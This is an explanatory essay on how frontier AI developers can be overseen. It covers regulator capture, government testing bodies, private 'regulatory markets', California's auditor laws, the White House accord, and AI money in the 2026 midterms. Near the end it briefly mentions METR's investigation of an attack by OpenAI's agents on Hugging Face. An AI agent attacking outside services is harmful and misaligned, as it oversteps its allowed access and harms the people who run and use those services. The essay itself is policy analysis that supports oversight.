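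Such alliances can produce bad rules. In 1977 American environmentalists allied with eastern producers of high-sulphur coal to require power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Melnick cites a study which found that the resulting rules were worse for the economy and the environment than obvious alternatives. AI safety campaigners who ally with a large developer could likewise end up with the tests that suit that developer best. But Melnick also notes that the companies were usually the junior partners in these alliances, and that a company's profit from a rule does not show that the company caused it.

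Passing a law is also easier than keeping an agency faithful to it. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein described how public attention fades after a law passes and how the regulator, left without allies, gradually gives in to the industry. The reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew this theory and tried to prevent this. They wrote strict deadlines into environmental laws and allowed citizens to sue. Some groups used the legal fees they recovered in one case to help pay for the next, so the law helped to fund outside monitoring. Congress monitored the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) too, and in the 1970s and 1980s EPA officials appeared before its committees 50 to 100 times a year. Melnick's judgment that the reformers largely succeeded is the best evidence for the view that design matters.

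AI campaigners may not be able to repeat this success. Greg Wetstone of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told a conference in 1998 that his side won when the media paid attention. He added, "When the issues are highly technical or are resolved in the backroom, we lose." Most decisions about testing frontier models are highly technical and made in private.

### Allies and experts

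Legislators who cannot watch an agency closely can at least try to choose one that shares their aims. Political scientists call this the ally principle. It also holds that legislators should give an agency more freedom the more closely it shares their aims. But the people who share the public's aims may not be the ones who understand the subject.

A common way to model the choice is to add two kinds of error. Let *b* be the gap between the strictness that an official prefers and the strictness that the legislature would want if it knew the facts. Let *s* be the typical size of her honest mistakes. If large misses matter more than small ones and her mistakes are as likely to be too strict as too lax, the expected loss is:

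*b*² + *s*²

On the ten-point scale, a loyal ally with little technical knowledge might have *b* = 0 and *s* = 3, for a loss of 9. An engineer who used to work for a developer might have *b* = 2 and *s* = 1, for a loss of 5. The engineer is the better choice until her sympathy for the industry reaches about 2.8 points. But a legislature can judge her knowledge from her career far more easily than it can measure her sympathies, so it can't be sure she is below that threshold.

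Experts may also tend to have strong opinions. Magazinnik summarises a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, which assumes that government cannot match private pay. Under that assumption, only officials who care a great deal about policy have a reason to master a difficult subject, and they will do so only if they have enough discretion to act on what they learn. Legislators must therefore choose between compliant officials who know little and capable ones with strong views. In AI, those views might be fear of catastrophe or enthusiasm for the technology.

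### The reform programme

For AI, this theory supports a statutory basis for testing bodies, secure funding, a right to publish, and several overseers who can check one another.

Setting out CAISI's tasks in a statute would benefit the public because laws are hard to change. The executive would need both houses of Congress to alter those tasks. The statute could also specify which failure officials should fear most. Wilson observed that officials are often preoccupied with avoiding a catastrophe, and DeLong notes that agencies define "catastrophe" differently. An FDA official feared approving a harmful drug more than delaying a useful one, while officials at the Civil Aeronautics Board feared the bankruptcy of a major airline. If a testing body must both find dangers and serve as the industry's contact point, its staff may come to fear angering developers.

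Secure funding would let a testing body run its own experiments instead of relying on the developer's, and would make it harder for politicians to punish the body for an unwelcome finding. But budgets are also one of the easiest ways for legislators to control an agency. McCubbins and colleagues point out that Congress can attach a clause to a spending bill to stop an agency from pursuing a particular case. Any protection against political revenge therefore also makes it harder for legislators to correct an agency that has gone wrong.

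A right to publish would let the testing body itself act as a fire alarm by warning the public directly. Few voters could interpret its experiments, but many would understand a statement that a developer had released a model against the body's advice. The right would need limits because officials would have to withhold details that could help an attacker, and whoever set those limits could abuse them.

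In an October 2026 paper, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts, which would keep the added cost manageable. The arrangement would resemble FedRAMP, the government's scheme for authorising cloud services.

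The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the firms that receive early access to powerful models. This would add a small form of fire-alarm oversight, because a firm that the government had wrongly rejected, or a competitor that spotted an unqualified firm on the list, could cite the criteria in a complaint.

The assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would also appoint the assessors and already pays them for other work. An administration could probably adopt both proposals without Congress, but the next administration could then drop them just as easily.

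### Fires that nobody outside can see

Fire-alarm oversight works only if people outside the company can see the problems they are meant to report. A frontier developer decides what to train, which tests to run and whether the results are good enough before any customer has used the model. It may also use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. Its employees may notice a problem, but they could lose their jobs for reporting it.

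Any complaints about a testing body would mostly concern one kind of mistake. If it delays a safe model, the developer will complain at once, but if it approves a dangerous one, nobody may find out until the model has done harm. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, warns that outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated. Testers who heard complaints only from developers would have good reason to avoid upsetting them.

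Reformers reply that the law could require developers to tell the regulator about serious failures, even those nobody outside the company had noticed. Developers would still have a motive to conceal incidents, so reporting duties and independent audits work much better together than apart. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $100 million, and that the regulator would discover a concealed incident one time in ten. The fine for concealment would have to exceed $1 billion before concealment cost more, on average, than reporting. If auditors who compared the developer's internal records with its reports could raise the chance of discovery to one in two, any fine above $200 million would be enough.

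Inspection goes further, since officials examine the developer's work themselves and can do so before a model is released. It is what McCubbins and Schwartz called police-patrol oversight, and it carries the expense they hoped legislators could avoid. It also needs a legal right of entry and inspectors who understand what they find. Legislators could shift some of the expense to developers by requiring them to prove their models are safe, as drug law requires of drug makers, so that inspectors check evidence of safety instead of producing it. Inspectors could also choose at random, and at short notice, which tests to check. A developer that can't predict their choice has a reason to run all of its tests properly.

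## The case for voluntary cooperation and private overseers

Some people doubt that governments will get the legal powers and specialists they need for inspections fast enough to keep up with frontier developers. They would rather ask developers to cooperate, or license private firms to do most of the oversight.

### A tester that cannot punish

CAISI and UK AISI cannot compel developers, so they test models in partnership with the companies that make them. The British government founded UK AISI in the belief that governments have "a key role to play in providing publicly accountable evaluations" (quoted in Hadfield and Clark, 2026, *Regulatory Markets*).

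Defenders of partnership argue that developers tell more to a tester who can't punish them. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help someone attack water supplies. Government specialists could help fix the problem, which would save the developer $10 million later. But suppose they can also delay the release, which would cost the developer $100 million. The developer then expects to gain from consulting them only if it thinks the chance of a delay is below 10 percent. If they can't delay the release, it expects to gain from consulting them.

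A partnership can also begin before a legislature acts. UK AISI started testing models without an act of Parliament, and its staff can replace an outdated test as soon as they notice the problem. An American agency that had written the test into a rule would usually have to go through notice and comment to change it.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June 2026 executive order requesting early access to powerful models. Anthropic looked forward to helping the White House carry it out. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wanted democratic institutions to continue developing safety frameworks with help from technical experts. Companies have good reason to praise a request they can refuse, so their approval is weak evidence that the order serves the public.

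The argument about candour also doesn't cover problems that developers have no reason to share. In the example, the developer consults the specialists because it expects to save $10 million. If it found a flaw that nobody could fix, it would gain nothing by telling them, and it might fear that they would tell someone with the power to act. CAISI's own lack of powers may not reassure a developer that knows the centre's senior staff are to report to White House officials. Partnership therefore best suits problems that developers want solved, but the public also needs to know about the others.

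### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works for Anthropic, want private overseers but would require AI developers to use them. Anthropic would therefore have to buy the overseers' services. Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model.

They see two shortcomings in existing AI governance. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies can't turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough. Governments have therefore relied on private standards bodies, which creates the second, a democratic deficit, because engineers end up making choices that belong to the public. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, could write safety standards for riverboat boilers because everyone agreed that boilers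 should not explode. People don't agree that widely about when a hiring system discriminates.

Under the proposal, government would set the aims and private firms would compete to find the methods.

1. Government decides which outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, once they have shown that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
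3. Each developer must sign a contract with one of these regulators and pay for its services. The regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the developer and may collect fines. A developer that finds its regulator too slow or expensive can switch to another.
4. Government audits the private regulators and tries to defeat their safeguards. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of one whose results are poor.

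All the private regulators must achieve the same outcomes, so Hadfield and Clark expect them to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. Government might limit each regulator's share of the market so that developers always have an alternative.

They sketch how this could work for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license companies whose work gave "high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to help make biological weapons. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and keep revising their judgment.

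Applying the scheme to biological weapons is harder than applying it to self-driving cars, another of their examples. A government can count car accidents and see which regulator's clients have too many, but waiting for an AI-assisted biological attack before revoking a licence would be too late. The expert group would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which requires much of the technical knowledge that governments are supposed to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need expertise to evaluate private regulators, and they do not claim that the scheme suits every case.

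Hadfield and Clark also note that China fairly quickly followed its 2023 measures on generative AI with a detailed technical standard. It requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. They caution that the standard's effect on the systems' quality and cost is unknown, and that the Chinese state can intervene in companies more directly than a democracy can. Still, the example suggests that the technical deficit depends partly on political will.

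### A bargain instead of a duty

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which government would authorise and oversee several private bodies. A developer could ask one of them to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. The law would then protect the certified developer from tort liability (lawsuits over injury or damage) when customers misused its models.

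The private bodies would oversee the whole company instead of individual models. Ball points out that developers adjust their models almost every week. He also notes that legislators and officials designed many legal thresholds for frontier models before "reasoning" models appeared, and that those thresholds would have missed the new models. Overseeing the company would also cover models used only internally.

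How much a developer gains from the bargain depends on the courts. If certification costs $20 million a year, a developer that expects to lose $50 million a year in lawsuits over misuse will opt in, but one that expects to lose only $5 million will not. The scheme would therefore attract few members in a country whose courts seldom held developers responsible for misuse. Where developers did join, people injured through misuse would bear some of the cost, because they might be unable to recover damages from a certified developer.

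Both proposals are meant to provide expertise without the need to build a large agency first. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to draw people and capital into inventing better methods of oversight, which they think the public sector is unlikely to produce. Ball wants rival bodies to test different technical standards. He adds that these bodies could pass safety research between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Fees from developers could also fund higher salaries for specialists than the civil service allows.

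The proposals treat regulatory capture differently. Hadfield and Clark worry about industry's influence over standards bodies, citing a study of American accounting standards in which industry groups supplied 60 to 65 percent of the responses to draft rules. They propose that elected governments set the aims and that private regulators need a public licence to operate. Ball objects to a central regulator partly on political grounds and prefers several competing bodies, with safeguards against a "race to the bottom". With several bodies, a developer can't control all oversight by winning over one of them, but it can look for the most lenient.

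### When to pay a private regulator

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study how governments should reward private regulators. In this kind of model, players gradually copy the strategies that have worked best for others. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator either invests in good detection methods or does the job cheaply and detects nothing. Companies see that choice before making their own. They can always be careful, always be reckless, or be careful only when their regulator has invested in detection.

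A reckless company can gain an advantage by moving faster. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth 1, and skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 40 percent risk of disaster. If both are careful, each can expect 0.5. If only one is reckless, it can expect 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6) because it usually wins and collects the prize sooner, while its careful rival gets nothing. If both are reckless, each can expect 0.45. Each company does better by being reckless whatever the other does, but both do better if both are careful than if both are reckless. These figures follow the model's formulas but leave out the cost of the precautions.

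A good regulator can change this. If it caught and stopped four out of five reckless companies, a reckless company with a careful rival could expect a payoff of only 0.18, less than the 0.5 it would get by being careful. But a regulator can't necessarily earn enough from its clients to cover the cost of good detection, so government has to add a reward.

Bova and colleagues compared two kinds of reward for regulators. A "bounty" pays the regulator only after it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator all along, unless the government discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. The table shows a simple case in which good detection costs the regulator 1 and the reward is 2, assuming that companies are careful when the regulator pays for good detection and reckless when it doesn't.

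| Reward | Good regulator earns | Cheap regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment to every regulator | 1 | 2 |
| Bounty for each company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive, if government discovers every miss | 1 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a regulator has to invest before companies decide how to behave. If its investment makes them careful, it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Regulators then stop investing, and companies become reckless again. The vigilant incentive rewards the regulator for preventing recklessness as well as for catching it.

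The vigilant incentive works only if government finds out what regulators missed. If government discovered half of the misses in this example, a cheap regulator would expect to earn 1, as much as a good one. A larger reward would make up for weaker checks, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous rewards can lead to over-regulation, which slows companies down where the risks are low. They conclude that regulatory markets would balance these dangers better than direct government regulation, provided government keeps a strong capacity to monitor the market.

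Bova and colleagues' model treats regulators that choose not to look for problems as the main danger. It leaves out regulators that find a problem and accept a favour to keep quiet. Bova and colleagues do raise one route to capture when they ask whether new regulatory firms could "avoid buyout from AI companies". They also assume that government is powerful enough to make every company use a regulator. Neither Ball's scheme nor the arrangements that American politicians adopted in 2026 would require this.

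### What California and the White House adopted

On 9 September 2026 California's governor approved two laws on private oversight of AI. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a scheme by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must publish its criteria and set procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance over a conflict of interest. It must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, so people from the industry will help decide who qualifies as an overseer.

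No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer that does hire one may pay reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

SB 813 was originally closer to Ball's bargain. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an AI policy group where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. Under the earlier versions on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. Under the signed law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This leaves injured people with more of their rights but gives developers less reason to take part.

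The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling such audits in California, according to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not assess their own work or have financial ties to the client beyond a reasonable fee, and they must report any gaps in the access they received. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. However, the audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it.

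The legislature weakened one of the bill's safeguards before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed version bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, so a lenient auditor could join the company a week after finishing. The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

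On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to work with an independent outside auditor who reports to an independent committee of the company's board.

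Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* quotes Trump saying the companies understand "they have to self-police".

The accord text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) asks auditors to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". This is a narrow task, because a company could pass with weak controls that worked as it had planned. The accord does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

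| Arrangement | Must a developer use an overseer? | Who chooses the overseer? | Who pays? | Who can disqualify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Yes | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Government |
| Ball's framework | No, but it gains legal protection if it does | The developer, from authorised bodies | Presumably the developer | Presumably government, which authorises the bodies |
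| SB 813 | No | The developer | The developer may pay | The state agency |
| AB 1405 | Only if another law requires an audit | The developer, from the register | The developer may pay | The state agency |
| White House accord | It has promised to, with no legal duty | The company | Presumably the company | No outside body |

### Overseers who need their clients

In every arrangement in the table, the developer chooses its overseer and usually pays it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks likewise chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. A bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could hire another, and critics accused the agencies of relaxing their standards to keep clients. Many bonds with the highest rating later proved nearly worthless. The American financial regulator had officially recognised the leading agencies for decades, so public approval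 of an overseer does not by itself keep it strict.

A licence that government is willing to revoke gives stronger protection, especially when the private regulator has many clients. Suppose a regulator has four equally valuable clients and finds a serious fault in one client's model. If it reports the fault, that client leaves. If it keeps quiet and government finds out, it loses its licence and all four clients. Reporting the fault is more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is above one in four. With two clients, the chance would have to be above one in two.

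This is awkward for frontier AI because it has so few developers. If three regulators shared five developers, each would have fewer than two clients on average, and losing one could put a regulator out of business. The limits on market share that Hadfield and Clark suggest would preserve competition but also keep each regulator dependent on a handful of companies. They accept that each market must be large enough to support several regulators, and the market for regulating frontier models alone may be too small. Regulators that also had clients in other industries would be less vulnerable to losing one.

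California's ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct pressure on auditors, but they still know that a satisfied client is more likely to return. Non-profits can also need a developer's help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI provided free. A developer can more easily obstruct an investigation that relies on such gifts, though this gift does not show that METR was lenient.

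Supporters of private oversight reply that a licensed regulator would often be better than the current arrangement, even if it sometimes favoured its clients. Developers now do most red teaming themselves or choose outside testers who hold no public licence. Hadfield and Clark also propose that government measure results and attack the safeguards directly, so that a lenient regulator would risk being exposed. Ball presents his scheme as a trial in which different approaches compete with one another and with the status quo.

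These replies are more convincing for regulatory markets than for the White House accord, under which the government has no licence to revoke. A legislature could go further and let a public agency assign each developer's auditor, while the developer still pays. An auditor would then have little to gain by pleasing its client. But developers could no longer switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, and Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of switching to push regulators to develop better methods.

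Private oversight can also lengthen the chain of delegation. If each handover preserved 90 percent of what the public wanted, adding a fifth would reduce the total preserved from about 66 percent to 59 percent. Supporters can answer that a private regulator might replace a government tester, leaving the chain no longer than before, and that a good one might lose less of what the public wanted. Full replacement is hard, however, because government would still need people who understood the models well enough to notice what a private regulator had missed. Bova and colleagues therefore describe regulatory markets as a complement to the government's own monitoring of AI companies, not a substitute for it.

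## Can a large, loosely organised public move legislators?

Legislators would have to vote for any law that made developers use a licensed overseer or admit an inspector. Each developer has far more reason to lobby them about such a law than any single citizen has. Political scientists have argued for two decades about whether American legislators respond to ordinary citizens at all. In the November 2026 midterm elections, AI became a big enough issue to test some of their claims.

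### Whose wishes become law

The best-known pessimistic answer comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens had collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about 1,779 proposed changes to national policy, such as giving the president a line-item veto. For each proposal, he estimated support among Americans with low, middle and high incomes, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. He and Page then added the positions of 43 prominent interest groups and estimated how much each group's support mattered with the others' support held constant.

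With every measure scaled from 0 to 1, the estimated influence on whether a proposal was adopted was 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. A proposal had about an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent citizens supported it and a 45 percent chance when four in five did. Support among average citizens made almost no difference by itself, and its estimated influence was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

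These estimates are hard to interpret because affluent and average citizens usually want the same thing. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 89.6 percent of the same 1,779 proposals. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the affluent got their way on 98 and average citizens on 87, a difference that could be due to chance. The affluent did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted. The government adopted 37 percent of the proposals that only they wanted and 26 percent of those that only average citizens wanted.

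Gilens answered, and repeated in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, that people can get the policies they want without having any influence, just as a passenger can get home without any say in the route if her bus happens to pass her house. Bashir (2015) points out in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that Gilens and Page's main claims are about cause, so counting how often people get the policies they want cannot refute them.

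Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a statistical problem in Gilens's earlier work. To separate the influence of the affluent from that of the poor, Gilens had looked only at proposals where the two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Some of these proposals had more support among the affluent and others had more among the poor, and analysing them together can hide the influence of the poor. The invented figures in this table show how.

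| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 35% |

The affluent prefer proposals A and B, and the poor prefer C and D. Within each pair, the proposal with 20 points more support from the poor is 10 points more likely to be adopted. But a line fitted through all four proposals is flat for the poor, as if their support made no difference, while the line for the affluent still rises 10 points for every 20 points of support. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Gilens and Page used a different method in 2014, but Enns argues that its results depend on an estimate of measurement error that nobody can verify.

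Enns also simulated governments that listened to only one income group. The other group's support still seemed to matter, because the two groups' opinions are so alike. He concluded that Gilens's data cannot separate the two groups' influence, and he does not claim to have shown that the poor have any. When he treated the public as a whole, its support predicted whether a policy was adopted about as well as the positions of business groups did.

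In an exchange titled *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changed the political conclusion much, since proposals that the affluent preferred were still more likely to become law, as A and B are in the table. Enns doubted that this was an advantage, because the pattern also held for proposals that most affluent people opposed. Both agreed that the data leave out the very rich. Gilens's "affluent" family had an income equivalent to about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the pay of two Californian schoolteachers. Public opinion therefore probably has some influence, but this research can't show how much it has when opposed by people who can give $25 million to a political campaign.

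### When voters are watching

Pepper Culpepper, one of the political scientists behind the Cambridge Analytica experiment, thinks the answer depends on an issue's salience, or how much voters care about it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) he compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Few voters cared about the subject, so legislators left it to company managers, who understood it and lobbied well. Culpepper argued that these advantages matter less as an issue becomes more salient, because politicians then have to worry about what voters think.

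If he is right, developers should do well when the question is which test results count as dangerous, and badly on issues voters have noticed. Polls give some idea of how much voters had noticed by 2026.

Most Americans already supported regulation in 2025. That September, 80 percent told Gallup that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to tell the Pew Research Center that they were more worried than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, cited an Edelman poll in which only 17 percent wanted greater use of AI in everyday life. In NBC's 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more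 harm than good, NDTV Profit reported. That question measured voters' mood rather than what they wanted Congress to do.

Support for regulation is weak evidence of how much the issue affects people's votes. Shortly before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Yet 56 percent told NBC that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, as Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported. These findings are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but rank only one first. In CBS News' own exit poll, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

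### The Senate and the state laws

The industry's most obvious defeat came in July 2025, well before AI was a leading election issue. The House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Much of the technology industry supported this attempt at preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

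The vote count exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted with the majority after a compromise failed. The public also had well-organised allies. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium, and each had a large stake in the result because they were defending their own powers. The vote fits Trumbull's argument that diffuse interests win through alliances, but it does not show that senators feared the voters.

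It also did not end the dispute. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Two networks of donors

By then both sides were preparing for the midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal regulation that would override state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) put its funds at $125 million. Its donors included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest heavily in AI companies.

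Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who wanted stricter regulation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave it $1 million. Its associated non-profit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

Reports of the networks' spending differ widely, mainly because they count different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal election records up to late October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) relied on Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

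| Reported spending | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests | Stan |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, all midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

The last two figures add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker found. Some of the difference is money that wasn't spent directly on races for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and Public First gave $3 million to another committee, which supported the Californian legislator Scott Wiener. Most of the rest probably went on advertisements about AI policy in general and on running costs.

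Even the largest total is modest compared with some other spending. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won in early counts, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 had won. These win rates of 85 and 59 percent are a poor measure of either network's influence, because Leading the Future gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and eight in evenly matched races could expect 44 winners out of 48 even if its money had no effect.

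Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future preferred primaries, where it thought money did more to make a candidate known and shape the candidate's views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It spent about $27 million on primaries and about $10 million on the general election.

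When Leading the Future entered close races, its candidates usually lost. Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Leading the Future also spent over $500,000 each on Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, who both lost.

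A donor may still gain something by backing a likely winner. It can hope for a meeting with the new member, and it needs relatively few allies in Congress to stop a bill. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," a spokesman for Leading the Future told reporters after the election. But a federal law overriding state AI laws would ordinarily need 60 votes too, so the same rule helps protect those laws.

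Some candidates supported by the Leading the Future network still favoured regulating AI. Byron Donalds, whom it backed in Florida's election for governor, came out in favour of state regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's biggest success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. In November 2025 the network made him its first target in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Weigel thought the attack had failed, because Bores had been far from leading a crowded field and could now present himself as the man the industry feared.

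The two networks then spent more than $20 million on this primary. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He finished second in June 2026. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted stricter rules did not have to choose Bores, and his loss is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation. It is also poor evidence that money decides elections, since the side that spent almost twice as much lost.

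The industry may have cared less about Bores than about the other legislators watching. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quoted Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, as saying the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out". If the threat works, most of its effect is invisible, because legislators never introduce the bills they otherwise would have.

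But Leading the Future lost support from donors after it won. Many OpenAI employees objected to what had happened to Bores, and Brockman dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Votes against data centres

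Voters could deal with data centres more directly, through local ballot measures. On 3 November, they voted on 41 such measures in ten states and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

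Other counts are higher. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, listed at least 50 such measures on ballots in 2026, and that voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November. Ballotpedia's total covers the whole year. Tallies can also differ in whether they treat the four zoning changes that Wilmington, Ohio, voted on as one measure or four. In every count, the industry won only once.

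Few of these votes were about AI safety. Many measures capped a data centre's electricity use, often at 25 megawatts, or delayed new projects for a fixed period, such as 180 days. Some were outright bans. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that more than half began as citizens' initiatives. The advocacy group Data Center Resistance claimed that companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in exaggerating that ratio, but the campaigners plainly had less money and still won almost everywhere.

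Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving one for Meta a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Voters can rarely dismiss officials over a single decision without waiting for an election that covers every other issue too.

These results are strong evidence that the public can organise against the technology industry, but weaker evidence about oversight of frontier models. A town is a small group, and a resident who expects noise, a drained water supply or a higher electricity bill has a large personal stake. Olson would have expected such people to organise more easily than a whole country. Residents can also see the building, whereas developers mostly test their models in private, and no town votes on those tests.

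### How much the election was about AI

The NBC question has the same limitation, because it asked about AI and data centres together. A voter worried about her electricity bill and a voter worried about rogue AI agents would both have counted towards the 56 percent. The figure shows that the two subjects together mattered to most voters, but not how many wanted stricter oversight of developers.

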